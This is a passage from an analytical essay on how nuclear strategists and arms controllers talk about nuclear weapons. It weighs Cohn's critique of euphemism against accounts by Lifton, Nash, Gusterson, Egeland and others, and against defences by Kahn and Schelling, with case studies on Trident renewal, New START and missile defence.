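A common language or a patient translator could help a lot if the two groups talk past each other only because they misunderstand each other's terms. Cohn's year at the centre suggests that the problem was more one-sided, since she learned the strategists' language and none of them saw any need to learn hers. Translation also could not change what the strategists counted in their theory.

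### Numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton began with how people respond to fear. Survivors of Hiroshima had told him in interviews that they quickly stopped feeling anything, although they knew that people were dying all around them. He called this psychic numbing and saw it as the mind's defence against something it cannot bear. In *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), Lifton and Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, extended the idea to people who had never been near an explosion, including the general public. They also described "nuclearism", a psychological, political and military dependence on nuclear weapons, to the point where people look to them for safety from the danger that the weapons themselves create.

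In Lifton's account, frightened people adopt bland words to manage their fear. Cohn's experience was roughly the reverse, since she learned the words for other reasons and then noticed that she was less afraid. But this fits Lifton's theory about as well as her own, because she arrived horrified and so had good reason to enjoy a vocabulary that made the horror go away.

The numbing theory's weakness is that it can fit almost any observation. Its defenders can take a weapons designer's nightmares as a sign of how terrible his work is, but they can also take his sleeping well as a sign that he is numb. They need some evidence that a calm person is suppressing a feeling, because otherwise "numbing" is just another name for not being upset.

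### The office

Henry Nash planned nuclear attacks for the US Air Force's Air Targets Division in the 1950s and 1960s and later became a teacher. In "The Bureaucratization of Homicide" (1980), he asked how he and his colleagues could have planned to burn huge numbers of strangers to death "without any sense of moral revulsion".

His answer had to do with careers and secrecy. The magazine Southern Changes, reviewing a collection that included his essay, described how ambitious young analysts picked targets in the Soviet Union and wrote justifications for them. An analyst whose target made it into the official "Bombing Encyclopedia" might earn a promotion and access to more highly classified information. An analyst proposing a steelworks could easily become preoccupied with whether his case was better than a colleague's, and because the work was secret, he couldn't describe it to anyone outside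 who might have been appalled.

Vocabulary plays only a small part in Nash's account, and "Bombing Encyclopedia" isn't even a euphemism. The account is closer to Musgrave's view that people change in order to belong, except that Nash's analysts wanted promotion and clearances more than companionship.

Some independent evidence suggests that office routine alone can lead planners to overlook a large part of nuclear war. The political scientist Lynn Eden studied why Air Force planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out the fire damage, although large weapons would start enormous fires. She traced the omission to the organisation's history of developing methods and expertise for predicting blast but not fire. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Eden found that planners underestimated how destructive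 their weapons were. As a result, the United States built far more of them than its own objectives required, and heavy civilian casualties became more likely even in attacks on military targets.

Euphemism does not explain this mistake. An analyst who made himself consider the predicted deaths, and called them "deaths", would presumably still have had a number that was too low.

### Learning to feel safe at Livermore

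The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent longer among nuclear professionals than Cohn did, and came to doubt that they were numb. He had been a peace activist and had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. According to MIT News, his views began to soften during a debate at a high school with a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed the warhead for the MX missile. The scientist believed passionately that his work was honourable. Gusterson moved to Livermore three years later, in 1987.

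He did two and a half years of fieldwork there (*Inside the Bomb Factory*, MIT Technology Review, 1997). He had no security clearance and could not watch anyone design a weapon, so he relied on interviews and on the social life of the town, including its churches. His book, *Nuclear Rites* (1996), ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people he had studied, including laboratory workers and anti-nuclear activists (Danny Reviews, 1998). Readers can therefore compare his account with his subjects' responses, which they can't do with Cohn's.

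According to the University of California Press's summary of *Nuclear Rites*, many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral, and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and Reagan's policies. Many activists had imagined them differently. Gusterson told the magazine Guernica that most of the scientists were quite sure the weapons would never be used, and that Lifton regarded this certainty as a form of denial.

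Gusterson disagreed. He argued that new scientists learned which feelings were appropriate to the job, much as medical students do when they learn to cut up a corpse, and that they learned much of this through nuclear tests. A designer spent months or years on a device, predicted what it would do, and then waited to see if he was right. A success raised his standing among his colleagues and gave him direct experience of controlling something outsiders called uncontrollable. After enough tests, scientists found it natural to believe that nuclear weapons in general were under control and that deterrence would work as reliably as the devices did. Gusterson compared the tests to rituals, hence his title. Unlike Cohn, who got her feeling of mastery from handling words, these scientists got it from handling bombs.

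A few of the weapons scientists told Gusterson that their work was part of God's plan to dissolve the Earth in fire and bring about the Day of Judgment. They were not refusing to imagine that the weapons might go off. The majority are harder to judge, because a scientist who is certain that the weapons will never be used may be pushing away an unbearable thought, or he may just believe the theory of deterrence, as nearly everyone he works with does.

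Gusterson applied the same analysis to his former allies, the activists. He argued that they learned to be afraid at meetings where speakers described what one bomb would do to the listeners' own city, and in a movement that treated fear as a sign of having understood the situation. His account usefully corrects the idea that only the experts had a special way of talking, but it does not settle which side was right. The danger of nuclear war depended on missiles, warning systems and political decisions, so activists could have learned their fear at meetings and still been right about the danger.

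### The British white paper of 2006

By the 2000s, critics looking for the language Cohn had heard could find very little of it in some official documents. Duncanson and Eschle (2008), in *Gender and the Nuclear Weapons State*, looked for sexual imagery, abstract language and unargued assumptions in the white paper in which Tony Blair's government set out its plans to renew Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear force.

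They found less sexual imagery than they had expected. The examples included submarine names, such as *Vanguard* and *Resolution*, and photographs of a submarine rising out of foam and a missile shooting into the sky, but the government seemed to avoid talk of potency and penetration. Abstraction was much easier to find. The government mentioned the weapons' "terrifying power" only once or twice, to explain why they would deter, and did not discuss what they would do to people. It said that anyone who assisted a nuclear attack on Britain could expect a "proportionate response".

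Duncanson and Eschle drew on a later essay by Cohn to analyse the white paper's unargued assumptions. Cohn argued that officials ultimately justify nuclear weapons with simple axioms rather than technical language. These axioms, such as the need to protect "our vital interests", sound self-evident and could support almost any weapon. The white paper contained many such axioms. The government called the deterrent an essential part of Britain's insurance against an uncertain future, while acknowledging that no state then had both the intent and the capability to threaten the country's vital interests with nuclear weapons. It warned about weak states that might shelter terrorists, but conceded that the deterrent was not designed to deter terrorists.

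Duncanson and Eschle concluded that the government was presenting Britain as a "responsible steward", a reluctant protector who owns terrible weapons but is moderate and law-abiding. They regard this as a masculine identity too, that of a prudent lawyer instead of a fighter, and think it disguised a policy that had hardly changed. Their method looks too flexible here, because if both boasting about missiles and declining to boast count as masculine, it is hard to imagine a defence policy they would not have called masculine. They said openly that they wanted to give campaigners against Trident more arguments, and they presented a first draft at a blockade outside the submarines' base in Scotland.

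Some of their specific criticisms are also weaker than they look. They thought the government's refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first abandoned a long-held policy of only retaliating, but Cohn had noted twenty years earlier that NATO doctrine already allowed first use. They also saw a contradiction between Britain's claim to an independent deterrent and its reliance on American missiles. The government could answer that independence meant the power to decide whether to fire, which doesn't require building the missiles.

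Their best point does not depend on a theory of gender, and anyone can check it by reading the document. The government announced a thorough review of the widest possible range of options but left out giving up nuclear weapons, because the Labour Party had already promised in its 2005 manifesto to keep them. Cohn had found much the same omission at the centre.

But a white paper can't show whether its writers had stopped thinking about the victims, or whether it persuaded readers. Parliament approved the plans in March 2007, but many Labour members rebelled. The language of restraint didn't bind later governments either. Blair had pointed out that Britain had the smallest stockpile of the recognised nuclear states, but in 2021 Boris Johnson's government raised the cap on that stockpile from 180 warheads to 260, as Duncanson and Eschle report in *Bombs, Brexit Boys and Bairns*.

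### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The propaganda account would be the easiest to test. A historian could compare the wording of secret and public documents that the same officials wrote about the same weapon in the same year. The 1956 target study provides half of such a comparison. If the secret versions were just as bland, the officials were probably not choosing their words to manage the public.

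It is harder to tell Cohn's explanation from Nash's, because people usually give up the vocabulary when they leave a nuclear job. Nash was haunted by his work after he became a teacher, which might mean that either the office or the language had kept the horror away. Interviews with retired planners who still write about counterforce and stability could help separate the two. If they are haunted too, the vocabulary was not what had protected them. Laboratory experiments on euphemism can't settle the question, because they measure how a phrase affects a reader within minutes, and Nash was describing the effect of years in a job.

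Lifton and Gusterson make different predictions about how a calm weapons scientist would react to photographs of Hiroshima. If the calm is a defence, as Lifton holds, keeping it up should take some effort, and the scientist should avoid the photographs or become upset if made to look at them. If he learned to be calm as a surgeon does, which is Gusterson's view, he should be able to look at them, talk about them sensibly and go back to work.

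History has also supplied a rough experiment. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and since then young designers have learned the old vocabulary without ever setting off a bomb. If tests were what made scientists feel secure, the younger ones should be less confident than their elders, and if the words were enough, there should be little difference. The comparison is not a clean one, because the laboratories built new experimental and computing facilities to replace the tests. Senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos describe these as another way to build and test a scientist's judgment, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*

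## The charge that arms control's own vocabulary protects the arsenals

Since about 2010, several critical scholars have argued that arms controllers share the strategists' language and have helped the nuclear states keep their weapons. The charge builds on Cohn's observation at the centre that two arms control proposals she was comparing both took a permanent nuclear rivalry for granted. Yet arms controllers spent the Cold War trying to limit weapons that the planners wanted, and many were as alarmed by the arms race as she was.

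Arms control is supposed to make war between armed rivals less likely, so its practitioners aim for stability and sort weapons by whether they help or harm it. Christopher Ford, a former American official, argues in New Paradigms Forum's *A Perspective upon Arms Control* that missiles with many warheads harm stability because they reward striking first. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but which never took effect, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles while letting both countries keep them on submarines, which are hard to find.

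The critics worry about the weapons that pass this test. Eight warheads from a submarine can destroy as many cities as eight from a silo, but arms controllers call the submarine stabilizing, which gives people who want to prevent nuclear war a reason to support it. In the 1980s, several Democrats in Congress who favoured arms control backed a new missile, nicknamed Midgetman, because it would carry only one warhead. Anyone who proposes to scrap the submarines too sounds irresponsible, because those are seen as the most reassuring weapons, and so abolition drops out of serious discussion.

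The last step does not follow automatically. An analyst can prefer submarines to silos while hoping to get rid of both, just as a doctor can think ten cigarettes a day better than forty without approving of smoking. The critics therefore have to show that people who adopt the vocabulary do in practice settle for stable arsenals instead of trying to eliminate them.

### Prediction, government and respectable weapons

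In *Reconceptualising Arms Control* (2014, first published as a journal issue in 2011), Cooper and Mutimer attack the field's claim to realism. The founders had offered arms control as a scientific alternative to the "fictional utopias" of disarmament, but Cooper and Mutimer reply that the founding texts read like science fiction. Herman Kahn, for example, imagined a blackmailer with a machine that could cool the Earth by five degrees a year. They think arms controllers imagined the future badly and without admitting it, though they don't object to imagining the future in itself.

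One of their examples is Hedley Bull's confident statement in 1961 that there was "no prospect" of a separate agreement on chemical or biological weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, and one banning chemical weapons in 1993. The founders also made mistakes in the other direction. Kahn, for example, thought the 20th century might see a world government. But Bull's mistake matters here because arms controllers have dismissed nuclear abolition with much the same confidence.

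Keith Krause, another contributor, sees arms control as a technique for governing violence between and within states. Its practitioners presented its methods as neutral and rational, and he argues that these became the standard of proper conduct by which everyone judged the alternatives. India and Pakistan, for instance, had to explain their arsenals in terms of deterrence that other governments would recognise as rational. On this view, a government that learns to describe its nuclear weapons in the accepted terms begins to look like a responsible owner.

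In Prague in April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and proposed to start with arms control talks with Russia. In his own article in the collection, Mutimer argued that arms control was the wrong tool for this goal, because it can limit and even reduce arsenals but works against eliminating them. Its practitioners fear that an unbalanced relationship could lead to war, so they come to see balanced arsenals as a means to security.

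If each side has 1,550 warheads and one hides 50 more, it gains an advantage of about 3 per cent, but if both have promised to have none, the same 50 give it a monopoly. The last cuts are therefore the most dangerous by the standard of stability, which might stop negotiators short of zero. That supports Mutimer's claim about where arms control leads, but it also weakens the complaint about language, since people who wanted abolition would have to deal with hidden warheads whatever vocabulary they used.

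The usual accounts treat the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) as victories for citizens' campaigns, but Cooper thinks the campaigns succeeded because they fitted the arguments that Western governments were already using to defend their modern precision weapons and military interventions. A guided missile looks humane compared with a mine that kills a farmer ten years after the war. While mines and cluster munitions became stigmatized, governments came to treat the trade in major arms as less of a security problem. In *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (2018), Cooper extended the argument to the age of empire and concluded that humanitarian arms control is not necessarily incompatible with colonialism or imperial violence. The United States is an awkward exception to his account of the recent bans, because it has more precision weapons than any other country but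 joined neither treaty.

### Abolition as a distant mountaintop

*The Ideology of Nuclear Order* (Egeland 2021) makes the charge most fully. "Nuclear order" is the usual name for the institutions and habits that grew up around the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members, including the five recognised nuclear states, promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Egeland calls this order an ideology, meaning a mental map people rely on so completely that they forget it is a map.

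Egeland reconstructs the map from five newspaper articles that George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn published between 2007 and 2013. Many readers were impressed that four retired American policymakers were calling for a world without nuclear weapons. Egeland noticed that they compared abolition to a mountaintop no one could see yet. Until it was visible, they wanted the United States to keep its deterrent, stop the bomb from spreading and pursue practical steps such as a ban on nuclear tests. They warned that the danger was growing quickly, but diplomats had been recommending most of their remedies for decades without much success.

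The abolition of nuclear weapons is such a distant goal that it is compatible with almost any policy. When Japan rejected the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, its foreign minister said the treaty differed from Japan's approach, which aimed at "a world free of nuclear weapons".

Egeland thinks many governments without nuclear weapons doubted the promise of disarmament from the start but went along with it because they expected resistance to fail. Others thought the pretence was useful. Richard Butler, a former Australian ambassador for disarmament, warned that if the nuclear states admitted they had been lying, several other countries would begin weapons programmes.

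Egeland's categories are very broad. He finds all or most of the same beliefs in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' 2020 Doomsday Clock announcement and in the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy. This may mean that the ideology is dominant or that his criteria are easy to meet. He also counted 728 *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019 that mentioned nuclear weapons. Just over two thirds concerned Iran or North Korea, and only 30 mentioned the rebuilding of arsenals or arms racing by the United States and other established powers. But Trump held summits with Kim Jong Un and withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in those years, so editors had ordinary reasons for this striking imbalance.

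Events since 2021 weaken another part of his account. He argued that NPT review conferences sustain the order by periodically producing an agreement that nobody carries out, as in 2000 and 2010, with failures in between. After the failure of 2015, this implied that another agreement would follow, although he added that the ban treaty might disrupt the pattern. But the 2022 conference failed too, and so did the effort to reach agreement in 2026, judging by the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). If the nuclear states needed these agreements to justify their arsenals, we would expect them to have tried harder to get one.

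### Self-censorship and money

Analysts may avoid the subject of abolition for reasons that have little to do with vocabulary. Benoît Pelopidas argued in a 2016 article that scholars of nuclear weapons censor themselves and are too confident that governments can manage the weapons safely. Officials do something similar. In an example from Pelopidas that Egeland repeats, Robert McNamara asked Congress in the 1960s for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he believed he would lose his credibility if he asked for fewer.

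In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas then looked at who pays for the research by examining the published donors of 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. Fifty-eight per cent listed money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, and 91 per cent from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, then the top-ranked defence think tank, listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from eleven such companies in the 2018 fiscal year. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London listed between $0.7 million and $1.1 million from ten.

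The figure for governments is less damning than it looks, because Egeland and Pelopidas counted money from 39 of them, including every member of NATO, so a grant from the Danish foreign ministry would qualify. They also write that every think tank in the sample took money from one kind of donor or the other, but by their own percentages, with 56 per cent taking both, only about 42 of the 45 did. Few think tanks disclose which projects a donation supported. An earlier article on such donations in Responsible Statecraft (2021) conceded that nobody knew how the money had influenced the think tanks' work.

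The interviews are more revealing. All but one or two of the nine current and former think tank analysts admitted censoring themselves. One had resigned after a director cancelled a research project and said its main funder had pressed for this. A former grant manager for the foreign ministry of a country under an ally's nuclear protection said the ministry had promoted conservative "step-by-step" arms control thinkers and tried to avoid the ban treaty. Interviews with nine analysts, some recruited through other interviewees, cannot show how common self-censorship and funder influence are, and Egeland and Pelopidas do not claim that they can.

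They think donors rarely make analysts change their conclusions and most often influence the field by helping to decide which analysts have jobs. This is also a rival to Cohn's explanation, because someone who writes about strategic stability for thirty years may believe every word and may have believed it before she learned the vocabulary. Foundations with no stake in the weapons can have a similar effect. Hewlett and MacArthur left the field for lack of measurable progress, according to the Wilson Center. An abolitionist usually has even less progress to report than someone who works on missile limits.

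### The New START bargain

New START, the treaty that followed Obama's Prague speech, is a good test of the charge. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it on 8 April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and explicitly allowed both to modernize and replace their weapons. Mutimer saw it as another instance of the old practice.

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators are enough to block one. In December 2009, before the negotiators had finished, all 40 Republican senators and the independent Joseph Lieberman wrote to Obama to insist that any cuts come with a programme to modernize the arsenal. When the vote came, the Democrats and their allies held 58 of the 100 seats, so they would have needed nine Republican votes if every senator had been present.

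In May 2010 the administration sent the Senate a ten-year plan to spend about $80 billion on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. In November it raised the figure for laboratories and factories to about $85 billion. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour, and required Obama to certify that he intended to modernize or replace all three kinds of delivery system.

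The need for Republican votes explains most of this. Senator Lamar Alexander, one of the 13, used no euphemism when he told his colleagues that the treaty left the country "enough nuclear warheads to blow any attacker to kingdom come". He also told them that Obama had committed himself to the $85 billion plan.

The vocabulary may have mattered more to people who wanted disarmament and now had to accept a larger weapons budget. In Prague, Obama had promised to keep the arsenal "safe, secure and effective" for as long as nuclear weapons existed. In January 2010, Shultz and his three co-authors published "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent". Supporters of abolition could hear from its most famous advocates that investing in the weapons was consistent with getting rid of them. This probably made the bargain easier to accept, but someone who described it plainly as paying to rebuild the arsenal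 in exchange for limits and inspections might have accepted it too.

It is also unclear how much the treaty added to the programme. The submarines and missiles were ageing, and some replacement was likely under any president who meant to keep them. Obama's budget had already requested nearly 10 per cent more for warhead work in February 2010, though that was after the senators' letter. In 2012 his administration postponed a plutonium laboratory it had promised during the treaty debate.

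### Whether abolition had a path

Arms controllers can answer that no nuclear power was willing to disarm in 1972 or 2010, so they negotiated the limits they could get, and that a treaty that limited missiles and let inspectors count them was better than a resolution that changed nothing. The world's arsenals have fallen by more than four fifths from their peak. Much of that fall came with the end of the Cold War, so arms control doesn't explain all of it, but the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that arms control simply protected the weapons.

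Governments also had aims other than stability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that policymakers have typically pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Cameron gives the vocabulary a smaller role than the critics do, but his account supports their suspicion that the agreements served the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

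Some specialists have criticized the vocabulary without leaving the field. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, grants that analysis in terms of strategic stability sometimes led to constructive negotiations and successful ratification campaigns, but thinks it has become more of a hindrance than a help. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, published an article whose summary says that nuclear weapons "are not stabilising". A recent Carnegie Endowment study treats abolition as one of three options for nuclear competition, alongside two forms of deterrence.

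Arms controllers also doubt that abolition would be safe. Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, a dozen countries would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice, and every crisis would start a race to do so. Abolitionists need to answer that argument. But the claim that abolition can't be achieved is partly a forecast, and Bull's forecast about chemical and biological weapons was wrong. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, so at least one government has managed to give up its own arsenal. McNamara's example suggests how such forecasts can persist untested. If every official asks only for what he expects others to accept, nobody learns whether they would have accepted more.

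### The ban treaty and the victims

The critics' practical answer is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments adopted in 2017. Its drafters wrote about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of nuclear weapons, the suffering of survivors and the harm that testing did to indigenous peoples. In Cohn's terms, they made people the reference point, and they wrote no exception for weapons that help stability.

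Delegates spoke in the same way at the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told them that nuclear testing and use had "destroyed countless lives and livelihoods" (allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'*, 2026). Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, spoke as a physician on behalf of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026). Governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up an international trust fund, and the nuclear powers remained outside the treaty (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

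Diplomats can negotiate about nuclear weapons in language that includes the victims, but some supporters of that language claim more for it. The Loop's *Disarming deterrence and abolishing nuclear weapons* welcomes a new UN panel on the effects of nuclear war as a source of knowledge based on "lived experience, not theoretical concepts". Survivors can describe Hiroshima, but nobody has lived through a war with thousands of warheads, so researchers have to use models to estimate what one would do to harvests.

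Egeland himself attaches little importance to the treaty's wording. He says its humanitarian message repeated ideals the nuclear states already professed, and that the novelty was countries without nuclear weapons writing a treaty without permission. The NPT obliges all its members to pursue disarmament negotiations, and by taking that obligation literally, these countries forced the nuclear states to oppose them openly. Egeland infers from this opposition that stigmatizing the weapons has some merit as a strategy. The inference is weak, because governments also oppose treaties they consider useless or annoying. Cooper's account of earlier bans gives a reason for pessimism, because armies could present their other weapons as humane substitutes for landmines, but nuclear states have no such substitute for the bomb.

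### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, ending limits that had lasted fifteen years. The rebuilding programme continues, and in 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the decade to 2034. Critics can fairly say that the United States got temporary limits by agreeing to build weapons that will last much longer. Arms controllers can point out that SIPRI expects the number of nuclear weapons worldwide to start rising again, which is roughly what they had warned would happen without limits.

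The expiry counts more against the claim that arms control makes the arsenals look legitimate. If the nuclear states depended on arms control for legitimacy, the United States and Russia should have been reluctant to let their last treaty limiting strategic weapons lapse, and should now find their arsenals harder to defend at home. There is little sign of either so far, although less than a year has passed. A critic could reply that each government now justifies its weapons by pointing to the other's, but both could have done that since 1949, with or without arms control.

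## The defence of abstract language about nuclear war

Herman Kahn answered critics of the strategists' language more than twenty years before Cohn made her charge. His *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) discussed how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war, and many people objected less to his reasoning than to his having written the book at all. Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, replied that silence does not make a danger smaller. He thought forced prostitution lasted so long in Victorian England partly because respectable people could not talk about it. He granted that it is often better not to think about an evil that thinking can't improve. But he believed that governments could make nuclear war less likely and less deadly, so refusing to think about it could lead to more deaths.

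When critics complained of the "icy rationality" of RAND and of the Hudson Institute, which he had founded, Kahn was tempted to ask, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" He was assuming that unemotional thinkers make fewer errors. But planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades, and not because they were overcome by emotion.

Kahn's better argument was that some moral questions need numbers. He asked whether people who would accept some risk of war would say it was all right to risk half a billion or a billion lives, but not three billion. Someone who finds the question too horrible to consider still lives under a government that runs some such risk. The argument also applies to the colleagues of Cohn's physicist, who were pleased with an estimate of only 30 million deaths. If the estimate had fallen from 36 million because the war plan changed, and not just the assumptions,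 the change would have spared six million people. A group too upset to compare the two figures might have missed that.

Kahn preferred everyday language to euphemism, and thought that if it jarred, that was more reason to use it. A contemporary review in The New York Review of Books said his loose vocabulary made him seem callous when he was probably only trying to be unemotional. Kahn also blamed the critics for part of the gap between experts and the public. He argued that if people treat every detached discussion as wicked, specialists will talk in private, and everyone else will know less and be more shocked when they overhear them. Cohn, who had to learn the jargon before anyone would answer her, thought it was the experts who kept the public out.

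The Australian scholar Hedley Bull also defended the strategists. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) thought some of the attacks too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but granted that others raised important issues.

### Surgeons and insurers

Kahn asked people to accept the same detachment in those who study war that they accept in surgeons. Nobody expects a surgeon to look at photographs of the patient's children during an operation, or a surgical textbook to call a tumour deplorable. Actuaries are similarly detached when they price life insurance. They treat deaths as a rate per thousand, and if they get the rate right, the insurer will have enough money to pay bereaved families.

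These comparisons ignore whether the expert's work is meant to help the people it affects. A surgeon operates on a patient who has usually agreed to the operation and whom it is meant to help, whereas a nuclear planner prepares to kill people who have agreed to nothing. Surgeons also find out when they are wrong, because the patient gets worse, but no strategist has seen the outcome of a nuclear war between two countries with large arsenals. Detachment may still be useful to strategists, but they have fewer ways to discover that it has misled them.

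Kahn conceded more to his critics than his jokes suggest. He said the ideal analyst would have "a disciplined empathy", but that in practice the mind recoils from thinking deeply about nuclear war while staying conscious of the human tragedy. He accepted the loss of feeling as a condition of doing the work, but insisted that moral factors must never be missing from policy, so he must have expected somebody to restore them. In Cohn's experience, they could stay missing for days. Strategists, unlike surgeons, don't have to see the people their work concerns.

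### What enemies have in common

Thomas Schelling defended abstraction on the grounds that it lets people see interests that anger hides. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he imagined a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and knowing that the other has the same fear gives him more reason to shoot.

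The same problem can be written down for two nuclear powers. The invented numbers below stand for the harm your own country suffers.

| | The enemy waits | The enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0 | 100 |
| You strike, and its missiles are exposed | 10 | 90 |
| You strike, and its missiles are protected | 95 | 99 |

If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, the average loss from waiting is 100*p*. If the enemy's missiles are exposed, the average loss from striking first is 10(1 − *p*) + 90*p*, or 10 + 80*p*, which is less than the loss from waiting once *p* is above one half. A leader who thinks an enemy attack is slightly more likely than not would therefore do better to strike first. If the enemy's missiles are protected, the average loss from striking first is 95 + 4*p*, and the leader should wait unless he is about 99 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

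So each country has a selfish reason to want its enemy's missiles to be safe. It would be hard to reach that conclusion in the language of victory, or by thinking about how wicked the enemy is. The numbers in the table can also stand for deaths, so analysts can use game theory without making weapons the reference point. Cohn's complaint about that reference point applies to the particular analysts who chose to count missiles.

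A critic can reply that the table counts only harm to "you". It leaves out the people who die in the enemy's country and those in neighbouring countries who die from the fallout. An analyst could add them, but the prediction would stay the same unless the leader cared about them. The method helps show how two governments might avoid a war that neither wants, but it has no way to represent the objection that they should not be threatening each other's citizens at all.

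The word "deterrence" also implied a fairly generous view of the enemy. The historian Wilson (2025), in an excerpt from *Strange Stability*, traces the word to criminology, where theorists argued that fear of punishment prevents crime. William Borden, a law student writing in 1946, doubted that this fear would stop Stalin, since it did not even stop pickpockets, and concluded that the United States had to prepare to fight. American analysts made deterrence their main subject only in the mid-1950s, when more of them had come to believe that Soviet leaders would respond to consequences.

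The new language of deterrence did not commit anyone to restraint. Senator Brien McMahon used it in 1951 while asking for thousands of atomic bombs. Two years later Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked how much more deterrence the country would get from hundreds of thousands of bombs than from a few thousand, and thought the answer was not much. Robert McNamara later used a similar question to argue for a limit on the size of the force. Someone who wants to deter a war has much more reason to ask this question than someone who wants to win one.

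### Why defending a city could look aggressive

Defenders of the vocabulary can point to missile defence as a case where it helped to stop a weapon. Shooting down missiles aimed at one's own cities sounds harmless, and it takes several steps of reasoning to see why it might be dangerous.

Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and an American first strike would destroy 900 of them. The United States then builds a defence that can stop 100 warheads. The defence is nearly useless against a full Soviet attack, since 900 warheads would get through. But if the United States strikes first, only 100 Soviet missiles survive, and the defence can stop them all. A Soviet planner will notice that the defence is most useful to an American president who starts the war. To be sure of landing 100 warheads in retaliation, the Soviet Union now needs 200 missiles to survive a first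 strike. If a strike would still destroy nine missiles in ten, it needs 2,000 in total, so the American defence has given it a reason to build 1,000 more.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), says that most senior American officers found this sort of reasoning "odd". It seemed to mean that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces or defend its own cities. Their reaction is good evidence that the theory was more than a polite version of what the military already wanted. In the 1960s the theory appealed to many opponents of the arms race. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021) cites the standard history of nuclear strategy, which observes that accepting a balance of terror became a liberal cause.

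The Johnson administration nevertheless planned a light defence called Sentinel, with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect missile silos. This was an improvement by the standard of stability, because a defended silo helps a country to retaliate after an attack. But it also moved the protection from people to missiles, which is a literal example of Cohn's claim that the strategists' reference point was weapons rather than people. A strategist would say that protecting the silos protected people too, by making an attack pointless. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites.

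It is unclear how much of this was due to the theory. People who lived near the proposed Sentinel sites had protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, and many scientists doubted that the system would work. Even those who knew the vocabulary best disagreed about missile defence. Kahn favoured it, and complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on such questions were against it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* links three aims of arms control to beliefs about what causes wars. It connects stability with the belief that certain weapons do, disarmament with the belief that interest groups do, and the pursuit of advantage with the belief that aggressive states do. A treaty that appealed to people with all three beliefs did not need most of them to accept stability theory.

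Wilson is more suspicious. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that strategists talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, and that they often used the idea of stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many of them represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and they always argued for more research. A scientist could oppose building a missile defence and still ask for money to study one, so the ABM debate partly fits his account. But contractors would have earned far more from a nationwide system than from research, so the scientists who testified against it were acting against the contractors' interests.

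The record on multiple warheads (MIRVs) is worse for the defence of abstract language. Stability theory could be used to argue both against MIRVs and for them. If the 100 missiles that survive an attack carry ten warheads each, they can overwhelm a missile defence that stops only 100 warheads, so MIRVs protect the ability to retaliate. The United States began deploying them in 1970. The 1972 agreements removed most of the missile defences that MIRVs were supposed to defeat, yet set no limit on the number of warheads per missile. The United States later cited stability as its reason for reducing its land-based missiles to one warhead each, but it did not finish until 2014, and it kept the spare warheads in storage.

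### A vocabulary for talking to the enemy

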